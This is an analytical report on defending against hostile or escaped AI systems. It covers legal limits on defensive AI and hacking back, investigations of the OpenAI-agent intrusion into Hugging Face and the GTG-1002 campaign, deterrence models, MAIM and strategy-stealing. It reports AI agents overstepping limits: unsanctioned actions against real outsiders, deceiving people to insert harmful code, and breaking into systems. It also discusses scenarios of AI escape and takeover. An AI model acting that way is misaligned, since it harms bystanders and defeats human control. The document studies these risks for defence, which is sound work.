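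WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) warns that immune systems, which recognize natural bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, might not react properly to mirror bacteria. The viruses and other predators that limit natural bacteria might ignore them too. Mirror bacteria could then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species. Most existing antibiotics wouldn't work against them. WHO thinks that scientists could develop new drugs and vaccines for people, with great difficulty, but that protecting all the affected species and the environment would probably be impossible.

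Esvelt's respirators and lamps might keep some people safe indoors, but they wouldn't protect crops. The reproduction number is also the wrong measure of success, because an organism that lives in soil doesn't die out when human transmission falls below a threshold. Since little could be done after such a bacterium was created, protection depends almost entirely on nobody creating one.

So far, restraint seems to be working. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries urged that nobody create mirror life unless strong evidence shows that the danger isn't real. In a Think Global Health article, the writers say they know of no scientist who still has the long-term goal of creating it. It also helps that the ability to create mirror life is, by WHO's estimate, at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. General AI could shorten that time for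 everyone who has it, and restraint would fail if a single group ignored it.

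## Legal analysis of what defenders may do

Laws, like promises not to create mirror life, restrain only those who keep them. A hostile group's AI can take over strangers' machines, steal money from bank accounts and deceive people into working for it. An aligned system can't do these things if its operators obey the law, since they would be liable for its crimes. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* calls this a fundamental asymmetry. This restraint asymmetry would put defenders at a disadvantage even if their AI were as capable as the attacker's.

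If one of the 9,990 aligned systems discovers a hostile one copying itself onto servers in another country, the aligned system may be able to break into those servers and delete every copy. In most countries, its operators would commit a crime by letting it do so.

### What agents did when nobody ruled it out

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test that gives some idea of what restraint prevents. In 122 runs, agents based on seven models had to solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network. AISI had left the agents' internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions, some aimed at real people and organizations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent used deception to try to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

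Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These rates are less reliable than they look, because one agent left material on the internet that later agents found and reused.

The agents took these actions to complete their assigned task. Nobody had told them not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem unsolvable by permitted means, but some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

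The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. The test therefore shows that models will try forbidden options, but it provides little evidence of how much an attacker gains from them. A defender's agent ordered to stop a hostile AI might deceive or attack bystanders for the same reason, so its operators can't count on it to stay within the law unless they set and enforce limits.

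### Five legal forms for a defensive AI

What a defensive AI may do depends on who runs it. Barten and Martin distinguish five forms of defensive AI, based on private security companies, the police, the army, the security services and a sovereign. They use "sovereign" to mean an AI that has taken over the functions of a state and closely advises its chief executive. The table applies their descriptions to three situations.

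| Form | Before an attack | During an attack | Across a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protects and monitors its clients' systems | Blocks the attacker on those systems | Has few options outside its clients' systems |
| Police | Can do little until somebody breaks a law | Stops the offender | Has no power of its own |
| Army | Prepares | Fights foreign attackers under the law of war, but usually not its own citizens | Can act, at the risk of starting a war |
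| Security service | Gathers information in secret | Disrupts the attacker in secret | Can act in secret, at the risk of escalation if discovered |
| Sovereign | Does whatever the constitution allows | Does whatever the constitution allows | Can act as a state, with the same risk of war |

Most of the 9,990 aligned groups are companies, universities and hobbyists, so they would have at most the powers in the first row. Barten and Martin suggest that a developer could hand its system to the government, which can legally do more. But a system with more power also does more damage if it turns out to be misaligned. Barten and Martin think the first four forms would have to answer reliably to a country's political leaders, and that a sovereign that didn't might need a democratic mandate. It is unclear whether voters would accept this, and having an AI run the state is uncomfortably close to the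 takeover that defenders wanted to prevent.

What defenders may do also depends on whether the dangerous system's owner consents. If the owner refuses to let them stop it, perhaps only the police may act, and only once the system breaks a law. An escaped system may also have copied itself onto other people's computers without their knowledge, and the original owner can't consent on their behalf.

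### A takeover that stays legal until late

The hard case for lawful defenders is an AI that gains power legally. The outcome depends on whether it commits its first crime while it can still be stopped. Suppose a system spends three years openly buying companies, commits its first crime on a Monday, and is beyond anyone's control by Thursday. Police who need a week to get a warrant would be too late, even though the purchases had been visible for three years.

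Aligned systems could delay the point of no return without breaking any law. They could compete for the same companies, warn officials or strengthen whatever the hostile system would have to attack. Legislators could also make an earlier step illegal, just as many countries already punish preparations for serious crimes, such as conspiracy to murder. For example, a government could forbid running a powerful AI that has not passed certain tests. Barten and Martin agree that governments can block AI projects before release if there is political support, which they think is missing now.

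A law broad enough to stop an AI from gaining influence by buying companies and winning arguments might also stop ordinary businesses and political campaigns. Barten and Martin warn that giving defensive AI more freedom could threaten citizens or make their lives worse.

### Breaking into an attacker's computer

In computer security, defenders already face the restraint asymmetry. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorization. It has no general exception for "hacking back," in which a victim breaks into an attacker's machine to end an attack or recover stolen data.

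As a rule of thumb, companies may do a great deal on their own networks but very little outside them (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, *Cyber Offense*, 2026). A company may set up a fake website on its own server and record the address of anyone who attacks it. It may also plant a marked file that raises an alarm when an intruder opens it. But if a thief takes the file and it keeps sending signals from his computer, the company may be breaking the law.

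An AI agent could cross this boundary by mistake. Raghavan and colleagues describe an agent that scans its company's network and finds a machine that an attacker has taken over. The agent might then act against the outside computers the attacker is using, which may belong to somebody else. The agent's autonomy doesn't protect the company from liability, and the software's developer might be liable too.

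Attackers often work through innocent people's machines, which is one of the main reasons for the ban. In a shared data center, disabling an attacker's server may also disrupt other customers. Aspen Digital adds that the attacker may strike back, and that each side may see its own moves as defense.

Congress has twice declined to pass the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have let organizations hack back. In *Delegating Hacking Back*, Stener attributes this to concerns about attribution (establishing who carried out an attack), foreign policy and immunity. A contributor to The Cipher Brief proposes a narrower legal right to interrupt a data theft in progress, but not to retaliate afterward. That would avoid revenge attacks, but the first computer to receive the stolen data may still belong to another victim.

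A general right to hack back would do more harm as the number of defenders grew. Suppose each of the 9,990 aligned groups hacked back against ten suspected attackers a year and identified the right computer 99% of the time. Together they would break into 999 innocent people's computers a year. Some of those people would have defensive AI too, and they could use it to hack back under the same right.

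### Licensed private hackers

The United States took a more cautious step in August 2026, when the presidential memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026) set up a program in which vetted companies may spy on foreign criminal groups' computers or disrupt them. The companies act on the government's behalf, and officials must approve every operation in writing. The program's directors can't approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that unintentionally targets a computer in the United States must stop and report it.

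The ban on hacking back remains in force for everyone else, and even approved companies take legal risks. The law firm Cooley explains in *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026) that the hacking law exempts authorized activity by law enforcement agencies, but that it is unclear how far the exemption covers private companies working for them. A US government contract also does not protect companies from prosecution in the country where the target is. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported in mid-October that the government had not yet settled how to pay or protect the companies.

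CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* warns that it could take months to establish whether a group is criminal or works for a state, and the chance to act may have passed by then. The memorandum reduces this problem by presuming that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. But this raises the risk that a company will attack a foreign government's hackers by mistake.

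The program would be of limited use against a dangerous AI. It covers foreign groups that commit computer crimes against Americans, and an escaped system with no owner may not count as a group. The companies would mostly be unable to reach copies running on American computers. Other governments could also follow the example and license their own companies to break into American servers. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* points to China's revision of its law on mobilizing civilian resources 16 days after the memorandum, but that is probably too soon for the memorandum to have prompted the revision.

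### What courts can authorize

Companies can also act against attackers through the courts. In 2020, Microsoft obtained an emergency order against the criminals behind Trickbot, a network of infected computers, and disabled the internet addresses of the servers that controlled it. Raghavan and colleagues recommend this approach because it is transparent and easier to defend legally. This year, Google took down dozens of web addresses, with court authorization, belonging to IPIDEA, a service that routes traffic through other people's home connections.

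With a warrant, the police can change private machines without asking each owner first. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, malware it attributed to hackers working for the Chinese government, from more than 4,000 American computers. French investigators and a security company had found a way to make PlugX delete itself, and the FBI used this method under a series of warrants over about five months.

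The PlugX operation is a close precedent for removing a dangerous AI from computers whose owners don't know it is there. But a hostile AI might not have a command that deletes it, and it could copy itself elsewhere while the police applied for the next warrant. The American warrants also covered only computers in the United States. Courts could issue broader warrants faster, but judges would then have less time to check whether the method might damage people's computers or expose their data.

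### Approval takes longer than the attack

Even a lawful response may come too late if a person has to approve it. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time," the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to others on the same network. In 2025, the average for criminal attacks was 29 minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds.

No comparable average exists for human approval, but the July test provides one example. AISI's staff began reviewing the agents' activity within minutes of an alert and had stopped all the runs within an hour. The staff were experts, and they didn't need anyone else's permission because the machines were their own. Even so, an hour is twice the average breakout time, and the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun about three days before the alert.

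Suppose an intruder is equally likely to break out at any moment and takes 29 minutes on average to do so. A defender who responds an hour after the intrusion begins is in time in only 13% of cases. One who responds after five minutes is in time in 84%, and an automatic system that responds after ten seconds is in time in more than 99%.

The FBI tells organizations to "defend at machine speed" but also to require human approval for important decisions by AI, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*. Organizations can do both if they decide in advance what the AI may do in an emergency. For example, a company could let the AI cut off a suspicious account at once but require approval before it shuts down a whole network.

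A mistaken automatic response does little harm if it is easy to reverse. An employee who loses access by mistake can call the help desk. But if the AI is allowed to disconnect a hospital's equipment, a false alarm could harm patients, and an attacker could trigger one on purpose. The case for human approval is strongest when the AI would act on somebody else's machine, because the defender may be unable to undo the damage or even find out about it.

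### Safeguards that block defenders

Some restraints come from AI developers rather than the law. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and data. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that this had happened during a test of its own models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company tried to use leading closed models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The records contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

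The company instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished its analysis in hours rather than the usual days. This also kept the stolen passwords in the records on its own systems, but the model was less capable than the best closed ones. Its chief executive told Fortune (2026) that "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an attack. SANS, which trains security professionals, expects security chiefs everywhere to recognize the problem.

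Hugging Face doesn't want developers to remove the safeguards, and reported the problem to them. A filter that accepts anyone who claims to be investigating an attack would also accept attackers who claim the same. Developers can avoid this by checking who the user is, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber. Prior approval helps a company that applied before it was attacked, but a small clinic that discovers an intruder on a Saturday night may have no approval and nobody to ask for it. Hugging Face advises defenders to set up a capable model on their own machines before an attack, which takes money and skill that many lack.

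### What lawful defenders gain

Barten and Martin also list resources that lawful defenders may get more easily, including money, staff, public credibility and help from the authorities. After the July test, AISI worked with GitHub, the website where the agents had been active, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people they had contacted. A criminal group couldn't ask for such help. Police backing can also deter attackers. When the FBI and its partners disrupted the Chinese hacking group Flax Typhoon, the hackers counterattacked but gave up once they realized they were attacking the FBI. Raghavan and colleagues warn that a private company wouldn't have this protection.

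Lawful defenders can also rent computing power openly and in large amounts. A hostile group may be able to steal some, but it loses the stolen machines whenever their owners notice.

Hostile groups can close part of the funding gap by stealing. CSIS cites some estimates that the United States loses more than $20 billion a year to cybercrime. If the ten hostile groups in the earlier example stole 1% of that, they would have $210 million instead of $10 million. The aligned groups' $9.99 billion would still be almost 48 times as much, but at about $3 million per break-in, the hostile groups could pay for 70 break-ins instead of three.

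Defenders who break the law to keep up could lose their advantages. Barten and Martin expect a public backlash against any AI that acts outside the law, and a stronger one the more powerful the AI is. Banks could freeze the accounts of the AI's operators, cloud companies could cut off their servers, and the police could treat them as suspects. In the extreme case Barten and Martin describe, the AI could keep operating even slightly outside the law only if it took over the world itself.

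## Investigations of past attacks and what they imply for deterrence

Defenders who can't block an attack may still prevent it by threatening to punish the attacker. Suppose an attack brings him a gain G if he gets away with it and costs him L if investigators catch him. If q is the chance that they do, the attack is worth this much to him on average:

(1 − q) × G − q × L

A calculating attacker gives up when this is negative, which means when

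q > G / (G + L)

With G = 10 and L = 1,000, the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1%, so investigators could fail 98 times out of 100 and still deter the attacker.

Punishing an attacker requires several successes in a row. If defenders notice half of all attacks, investigators identify the attacker in a fifth of those cases, and governments punish one in ten of those identified, the chance that an attack leads to punishment is only 1%.

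Mistakes make deterrence harder. If a peaceful group has a chance r of suffering the same punishment for somebody else's attack, staying peaceful costs it rL on average, and the condition becomes

q > (G + rL) / (G + L)

The threshold doubles to about 2% at r = 1% and rises to just over 50% at r = 50%. A government that punishes almost at random deters hardly anyone, because attacking adds so little to the risk of being punished.

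### Attackers who do not fear punishment

For Esvelt's zealots, L may be zero, which puts the threshold at 100%. It is almost as high for someone with an enormous amount to gain, reaching 99% when G = 100,000 and L = 1,000. The formula also assumes that getting caught deprives the attacker of his gain, but arresting someone who has released a virus doesn't end the epidemic. An attacker who keeps G even if caught goes ahead unless qL is greater than G, so if G is greater than L, even certain capture won't deter him.

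Threatening to delete an AI that has escaped its owner would probably do little to deter it from attacking. A system that needs to keep running to reach its goal would have a reason to avoid deletion, but defenders would presumably delete an escaped system as soon as they found it, whether or not it had attacked anyone. If it had copies elsewhere, losing one would also do little to hinder its goal.

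### The anthrax letters

Between October 4 and November 20, 2001, 22 people in the United States developed anthrax and five of them died. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) explains that the case began as a public health investigation. The FBI took over when officials suspected a deliberate act and found letters containing the bacteria.

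The bacteria belonged to the Ames strain, which many laboratories kept for research. According to the opening statement of Alice Gast, who chaired the review, the FBI collected samples of the strain from laboratories around the world and compared them with the material in the letters. The comparison led the FBI to a single flask, RMR-1029, at the US Army's research institute for infectious diseases.

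The FBI named Bruce Ivins, a researcher who had access to the flask, as its primary suspect. He maintained his innocence until he killed himself in 2008, so no court tested the case against him. That September, seven years after the letters, the FBI asked for an independent review of its scientific methods. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the reviewers agreed with the FBI about the strain but could not reach a definite conclusion about the source from the scientific evidence alone. *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11* (Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan, 2011) reports that they also found the FBI had overstated the evidence linking the letters to the flask.

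Even a perfect match would have identified only a flask, and the FBI would still have had to show which of the people with access to it had mailed the letters. The investigators had the letters themselves and a limited number of laboratory stocks to compare them with, but they might lack these advantages after an attack with an engineered virus. Someone who builds a virus from a published sequence doesn't need a sample from a laboratory's stock, and a contagious virus may spread far from where it was released before anyone notices it.

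### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its model Claude to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that the company eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed the group's accounts as it found them, worked out the extent of the operation and notified affected organizations. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

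Anthropic could study what the group's accounts had been doing because the group worked through Claude, but it needed other evidence to find out who was behind them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described some of that evidence in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely aims of China's Ministry of State Security. Its operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose.

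Anthropic gave outsiders little evidence to check. As *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains, investigators usually publish "indicators of compromise," such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of their computers, so that other victims can recognize the same campaign. Anthropic shared these only with selected partners. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the public report contained nothing defenders could act on. Secrecy can protect an investigation, but a government that wants to retaliate also has to convince its allies that it has the right culprit.

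The working hours are the weakest of Klein's clues. Anyone can imitate another country's office hours, and an AI that needs no supervision can work through every weekend. The case may also be unrepresentative. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for a Chinese state group to build its own tool than to use an American company's model. She suspects that the hackers wanted to be noticed. A simpler possibility is that they were careless. Either way, groups that try harder to hide may be missing from the public record.

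### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate real security signals from everyday noise. Several signals together revealed the break-in. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model the system used.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own research systems. Nothing at that point suggested a connection with Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report. The investigation then led to an account at another company, where OpenAI's agents had been storing files. The staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among these files.

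On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the exchange about the credentials his favorite detail.

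OpenAI made the connection a week after the intrusion ended, much faster than in the anthrax case. But this depended on both companies talking openly and on OpenAI wanting to find out the truth, and a hostile group wouldn't compare evidence with its victim.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop its agents. On June 27, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation but decided they didn't need to stop the run. On July 5, a second alert led staff to discover that agents had taken over an internal service. Staff shut the service down and tried to fix the problem, but the evaluations resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed warning signs and failed to act on others, and OpenAI accepts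 that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Outside researchers have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyze the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week includes the attack but not the two alerts or the investigation that identified the source.

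### What investigators could still find without a developer

The two AI cases suggest that attacks would be harder to trace if a hostile group trained its own model in private, because nobody else would have the developer's records. Investigators relied mostly on such records to identify the source in the GTG-1002 case, where the first sign of the operation came from Anthropic's service. They relied only partly on them in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face discovered the attack itself, and HiddenLayer, a security company, notes that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from its own logs and from logs recovered from an outside computer that the agents had used.

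| Evidence | Case | Available if the attacker trained its own AI? |
|---|---|---|
| What the accounts asked the model to do | GTG-1002 | No |
| Similarities to earlier attacks | GTG-1002 | Yes, unless the attacker avoids them |
| Working hours and holidays | GTG-1002 | Only if people supervise the AI |
| The victim's logs | Hugging Face | Yes |
| Logs on an outside computer | Hugging Face | Yes, if its owner keeps them and cooperates |
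| Alerts and files found by OpenAI | Hugging Face | No |

The remaining evidence shows what happened more clearly than who did it. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in its records and might have identified the source from that alone. A hostile group would presumably avoid leaving anything that names it.

In another case, the security company Dream recovered the workspace of an AI system that had been attacking Asian governments, according to TechRadar's *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense*, an opinion piece by a Dream employee. The workspace, recovered in July, let Dream describe twelve waves of attacks over about four days and count 85 compromised government accounts. The article does not identify the attackers. Dream sells security products and the article gives few details, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that investigators can learn a lot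 about an AI attack without help from the model's developer.

AI is also making the remaining clues less reliable. Investigators used to infer that a state was probably behind a very skillful attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this inference no longer works, because lone hackers now run campaigns that recently required a skilled team. Many attackers use the same freely available software, so finding it on a victim's computer doesn't identify any particular group. One suspected Russian group had AI monitor whether security products detected its tools and rebuild any that were detected, which makes published indicators of compromise go out of date faster.

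Developers' records can also mislead investigators. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anyone who looked only at the name on the account would have suspected the company whose key was stolen.

All this evidence comes from attacks that somebody discovered and chose to disclose. Developers report attacks that involved their own models, so the public record probably exaggerates how often a developer can identify the attacker.

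### The attacker's dilemma

The many-to-one problem reverses once an intruder is inside a network. As the security specialist Richard Bejtlich pointed out in 2009, the intruder then has to avoid detection at every step, and the defender needs to notice only one. Security specialists now often call this the attacker's dilemma. If each of n steps has an independent chance d of exposing the attack, the chance that at least one does so is

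1 − (1 − d)^n

If a defender has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing each action, the chance of noticing at least one of 17,600 actions is 83%. At 1 in 1,000 per action, detection is practically certain. Large attacks should therefore be easier to discover than small ones, and GTG-1002's sustained activity led to its discovery. If causing a catastrophe takes many steps, attempts to cause one should also be easier to detect.

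However, detection has to come early enough. GTG-1002 had already broken into some of its targets when Anthropic found it, and OpenAI's agents had already taken data from Hugging Face. Somebody also has to respond properly. If each alert has a 10% chance of leading to a response that ends the attack, three alerts have a 27% chance of doing so.

The steps may not be independent either. A group that has tested its tools against a security product may go undetected by that product at every step. Defenders can reduce this problem by watching for unusual behavior as well as known tools. For example, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends looking for automated accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human." An attacker can rewrite his program more easily than he can avoid doing anything unusual, although he can work more slowly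 to be less noticeable.

Conspiracies have often failed because a member talked. Klein thinks GTG-1002's work would have taken about ten people without AI. If each of ten conspirators had a 5% chance of informing the police, there would be a 40% chance that at least one did, compared with 5% for a single operator. General AI could do the work of the other nine, and a group that trained its own AI could make sure the AI never reported anyone.

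In biology, the attacker's dilemma applies mainly before the attacker releases the pathogen. Buying equipment, ordering DNA and testing the pathogen can each expose the attacker. After the release, the attacker has no further steps to take.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States might also deter each other from building dangerous AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that this is already happening and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to use AI to dominate the others endangers them whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and a state that expects sabotage has little reason to try.

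The sabotage could escalate in stages. A rival would first spy on the developer, then secretly interfere with training, for example by corrupting the data or making chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data center or its power supply, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the largest data centers are too hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend a building above ground from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

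Suppose a project costs $100 billion and world dominance would be worth $10 trillion to the state that achieves it. With these invented figures, the deterrence formula gives a threshold of 99%, so this plan would work only if rivals were almost certain to stop the project. Rivals could lower the threshold by threatening something more valuable than the data center, and Hendrycks and colleagues mention threats against other assets, but such threats make a wider war more likely.

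It is also hard to say when a rival should act. A missile launch is easy to recognize, but a data center that is training a superintelligence may look just like one that runs chatbots. If states wait too long, the new AI may already be able to defend itself, but acting too early may start a war over an ordinary commercial project. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree in advance on what would trigger each stage and to allow inspections. To protect a facility's secrets, an AI could carry out the inspection and report only whether the facility was breaking the rules.

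Sabotage may buy only a little time if the developer keeps copies of its software and model elsewhere. Deterrence also requires clear threats, which conflicts with keeping sabotage secret. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps a saboteur hide. But a state whose training run fails because of an ordinary bug may blame its rival and retaliate. Bombing a data center in a country with nuclear weapons is so dangerous that the threat may not be believable.

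Even if MAIM works between great powers, it would do little to deter small hidden projects, because saboteurs can only threaten targets they can find. In Byrnes's scenario, ten H100 chips could train a general AI in a little over three weeks. They would draw about 7 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric car charging at home, so they wouldn't stand out on a satellite image. Spies would have to find them within those three weeks and, in a world with thousands of such projects, identify the dangerous ones.

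A state could instead hold other governments responsible for any dangerous AI built on their territory. That would give those governments a reason to search, but they might not find ten chips in a basement either. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM works only if dangerous AI stays in the hands of rational actors, and they rely on nonproliferation to keep it from terrorists and rogue states.

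### Making owners and hosts pay

Liability can deter owners who mean no harm but might be careless, but it works less well when they can't pay for the damage they might cause. Suppose a safety measure costs an owner $50,000, and without it his AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million, so he should pay for the measure. But if he owns only $500,000, a court can't take more than that. His expected loss is then only $500, so he saves money by skipping the measure.

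Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer that had to cover the full $1 billion would charge a careless owner about $1 million and a careful one much less. But no insurer could cover a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity, and a group that hides its AI wouldn't buy insurance.

The companies that host AI systems are easier to find than their customers and usually have more money. If they were liable for ignoring warnings, they would have a reason to check who their customers are, keep logs and disconnect dangerous systems quickly. Such logs already helped Hugging Face, whose attacker worked partly from an outside application that the application's owner had left open to the public. Making hosts pay for all damage done from their machines would be harsher, because they would have to pay even if an AI took over a machine through a flaw that nobody knew about. It would also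 encourage hosts to monitor everything their customers do. Neither rule would affect a group that runs its AI on its own chips, at least until it attacks from somebody else's computers.

### Chips, accounts and engineered DNA

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to monitor shipments of advanced AI chips, keep inventories of them and have the chips report their location. After an attack, investigators could use these records to list everyone able to train the AI system used in it. If ten thousand groups had that ability, the list would contain ten thousand names, and it would be far longer if gaming cards were enough to train the system.

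Combining several kinds of evidence could shorten the list of suspects. Suppose a clue always fits the guilty group but also fits 1% of innocent groups. Among ten thousand groups, it would leave the culprit and about 100 innocent suspects. Three such clues, if independent, would leave an innocent suspect in only about one case in a hundred. A cloud account, a payment and a chip purchase could serve as clues, but they would not be independent if the attacker used the same stolen identity for all three.

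Engineered DNA may also contain traces of its origin. If DNA suppliers keep records of orders, investigators could search those records for pieces of the pathogen's genome and find out who bought them. They could also compare the design with the habits of known laboratories, since there are often several ways to build the same thing and designers have preferences. If a small group has never published anything, investigators would have no earlier designs to compare. The group could also make its own DNA, and it could have its AI imitate another laboratory's style, which might lead investigators to accuse the wrong people.

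## Scenario reasoning about a majority of aligned systems

When investigators can't tell who is behind an attack, threats of punishment stop deterring attackers, and defenders have to be stronger than the attacker. In the scenario with ten thousand groups, the defenders look much stronger, since 9,990 of the AI systems are aligned. People have used imagined scenarios and simple models to argue about whether that advantage would last.

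### The case for the majority

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano starts from a world in which people control 99% of all resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group is as good at gaining influence as the unaligned AI, then by symmetry all hundred parties should end up with equal shares of influence over the future on average, which leaves people with 99%. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

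The argument in Paul Christiano's "The strategy-stealing assumption" depends on the premise that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a matching strategy that gains them about as much "flexible" influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. If the unaligned AI gets rich by trading shares, an aligned AI can trade the same way and put the money in its owners' account. The aligned AI doesn't need to spy on the other one, because it only has to plan equally well. Some strategies work better for a majority. For example, a dangerous system can gain by cooperating with others that share its goals, but the aligned groups have far more potential partners.

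Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to true to be a useful starting point, though not strictly true. He also points out that a large majority doesn't have to copy a minority that is doing harm, because it can stop the minority instead.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the case more confidently in a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. If some systems go rogue, he says, "it's going to be my smart AI police against your rogue AI." He expects AI to improve gradually, with many developers close behind each other. He argues that breakthroughs spread fast even when the details are secret, because others will try something once they know it is possible. He concludes that criminals would never have better technology than everyone else. If a hostile AI tried to manipulate people, their own AI assistants would filter out its messages like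 spam.

Muehlhauser quotes an earlier, half-joking argument by LeCun that a specialized AI built only to destroy a malevolent general AI should win if both have the same computing power, because the malevolent one must also use some of its computing power to take over the world. But a group that only wants destruction doesn't need to take over the world, so it can use a specialized AI too.

Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, objects that even if we knew how to build safe superintelligent AI, it isn't clear how we would prevent others from building rogue ones. LeCun answers that we don't have to, as long as the good systems are equally capable. That is plausible for persuasion, since a message does nothing until somebody reads it, but equally good technology may not be enough to stop a virus, which can do harm without anyone's attention.

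### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways his assumption could fail, and thinks the most important is that people might learn to build capable AI but not aligned AI. The scenario with ten thousand groups rules this out by assuming 9,990 aligned systems. Rohin Shah, commenting on the essay, wonders how we would get into such a good position. If alignment remained unsolved, he would expect unaligned systems to end up with most of the resources. But he allows that developers might mostly solve alignment while a few people still built dangerous AI, by accident or on purpose.

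Aligned groups can't defend against destruction by copying it, even if they are a real majority. Taylor's argument covers contests over a fixed total, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, points out that the real world isn't like that. If a hostile group releases a virus, the aligned groups gain nothing by releasing another.

The same problem affects bargaining. In Christiano's example, 1% of the agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the other 99% can't make the same threat. He has no strong view on how serious this is. It looks worse with many small builders, because giving in to one group would encourage the rest, and the majority can't meet the same demand from all of them.

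People also need a habitable planet, while an AI with other goals may not. It could threaten to release a plague or ruin the ecosystems that people rely on. Machines are vulnerable too, because they depend on complicated infrastructure. But people depend on many of the same power stations and factories, so the aligned majority would do serious harm to people by attacking them.

Christiano worries less about recklessness, because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. When the commenter Wei Dai pointed out that some people want to kill everyone, Christiano agreed that such people have an advantage.

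The majority can also lose influence by spending on ordinary life. If an unaligned AI invests all its resources in the future and people invest only a tenth of theirs, the AI's 1% of resources could become about 10% of the influence. Christiano considers this a one-time loss, which the majority might recover by taxing savers. A bigger problem for his assumption is that people may refuse to use ruthless methods to grow, and would then have to agree to stop anyone who does use them. He thinks people have reasonable ways to share power and divide gains, but this would still be harder for 9,990 groups with different aims than for a few AI systems with simple goals.

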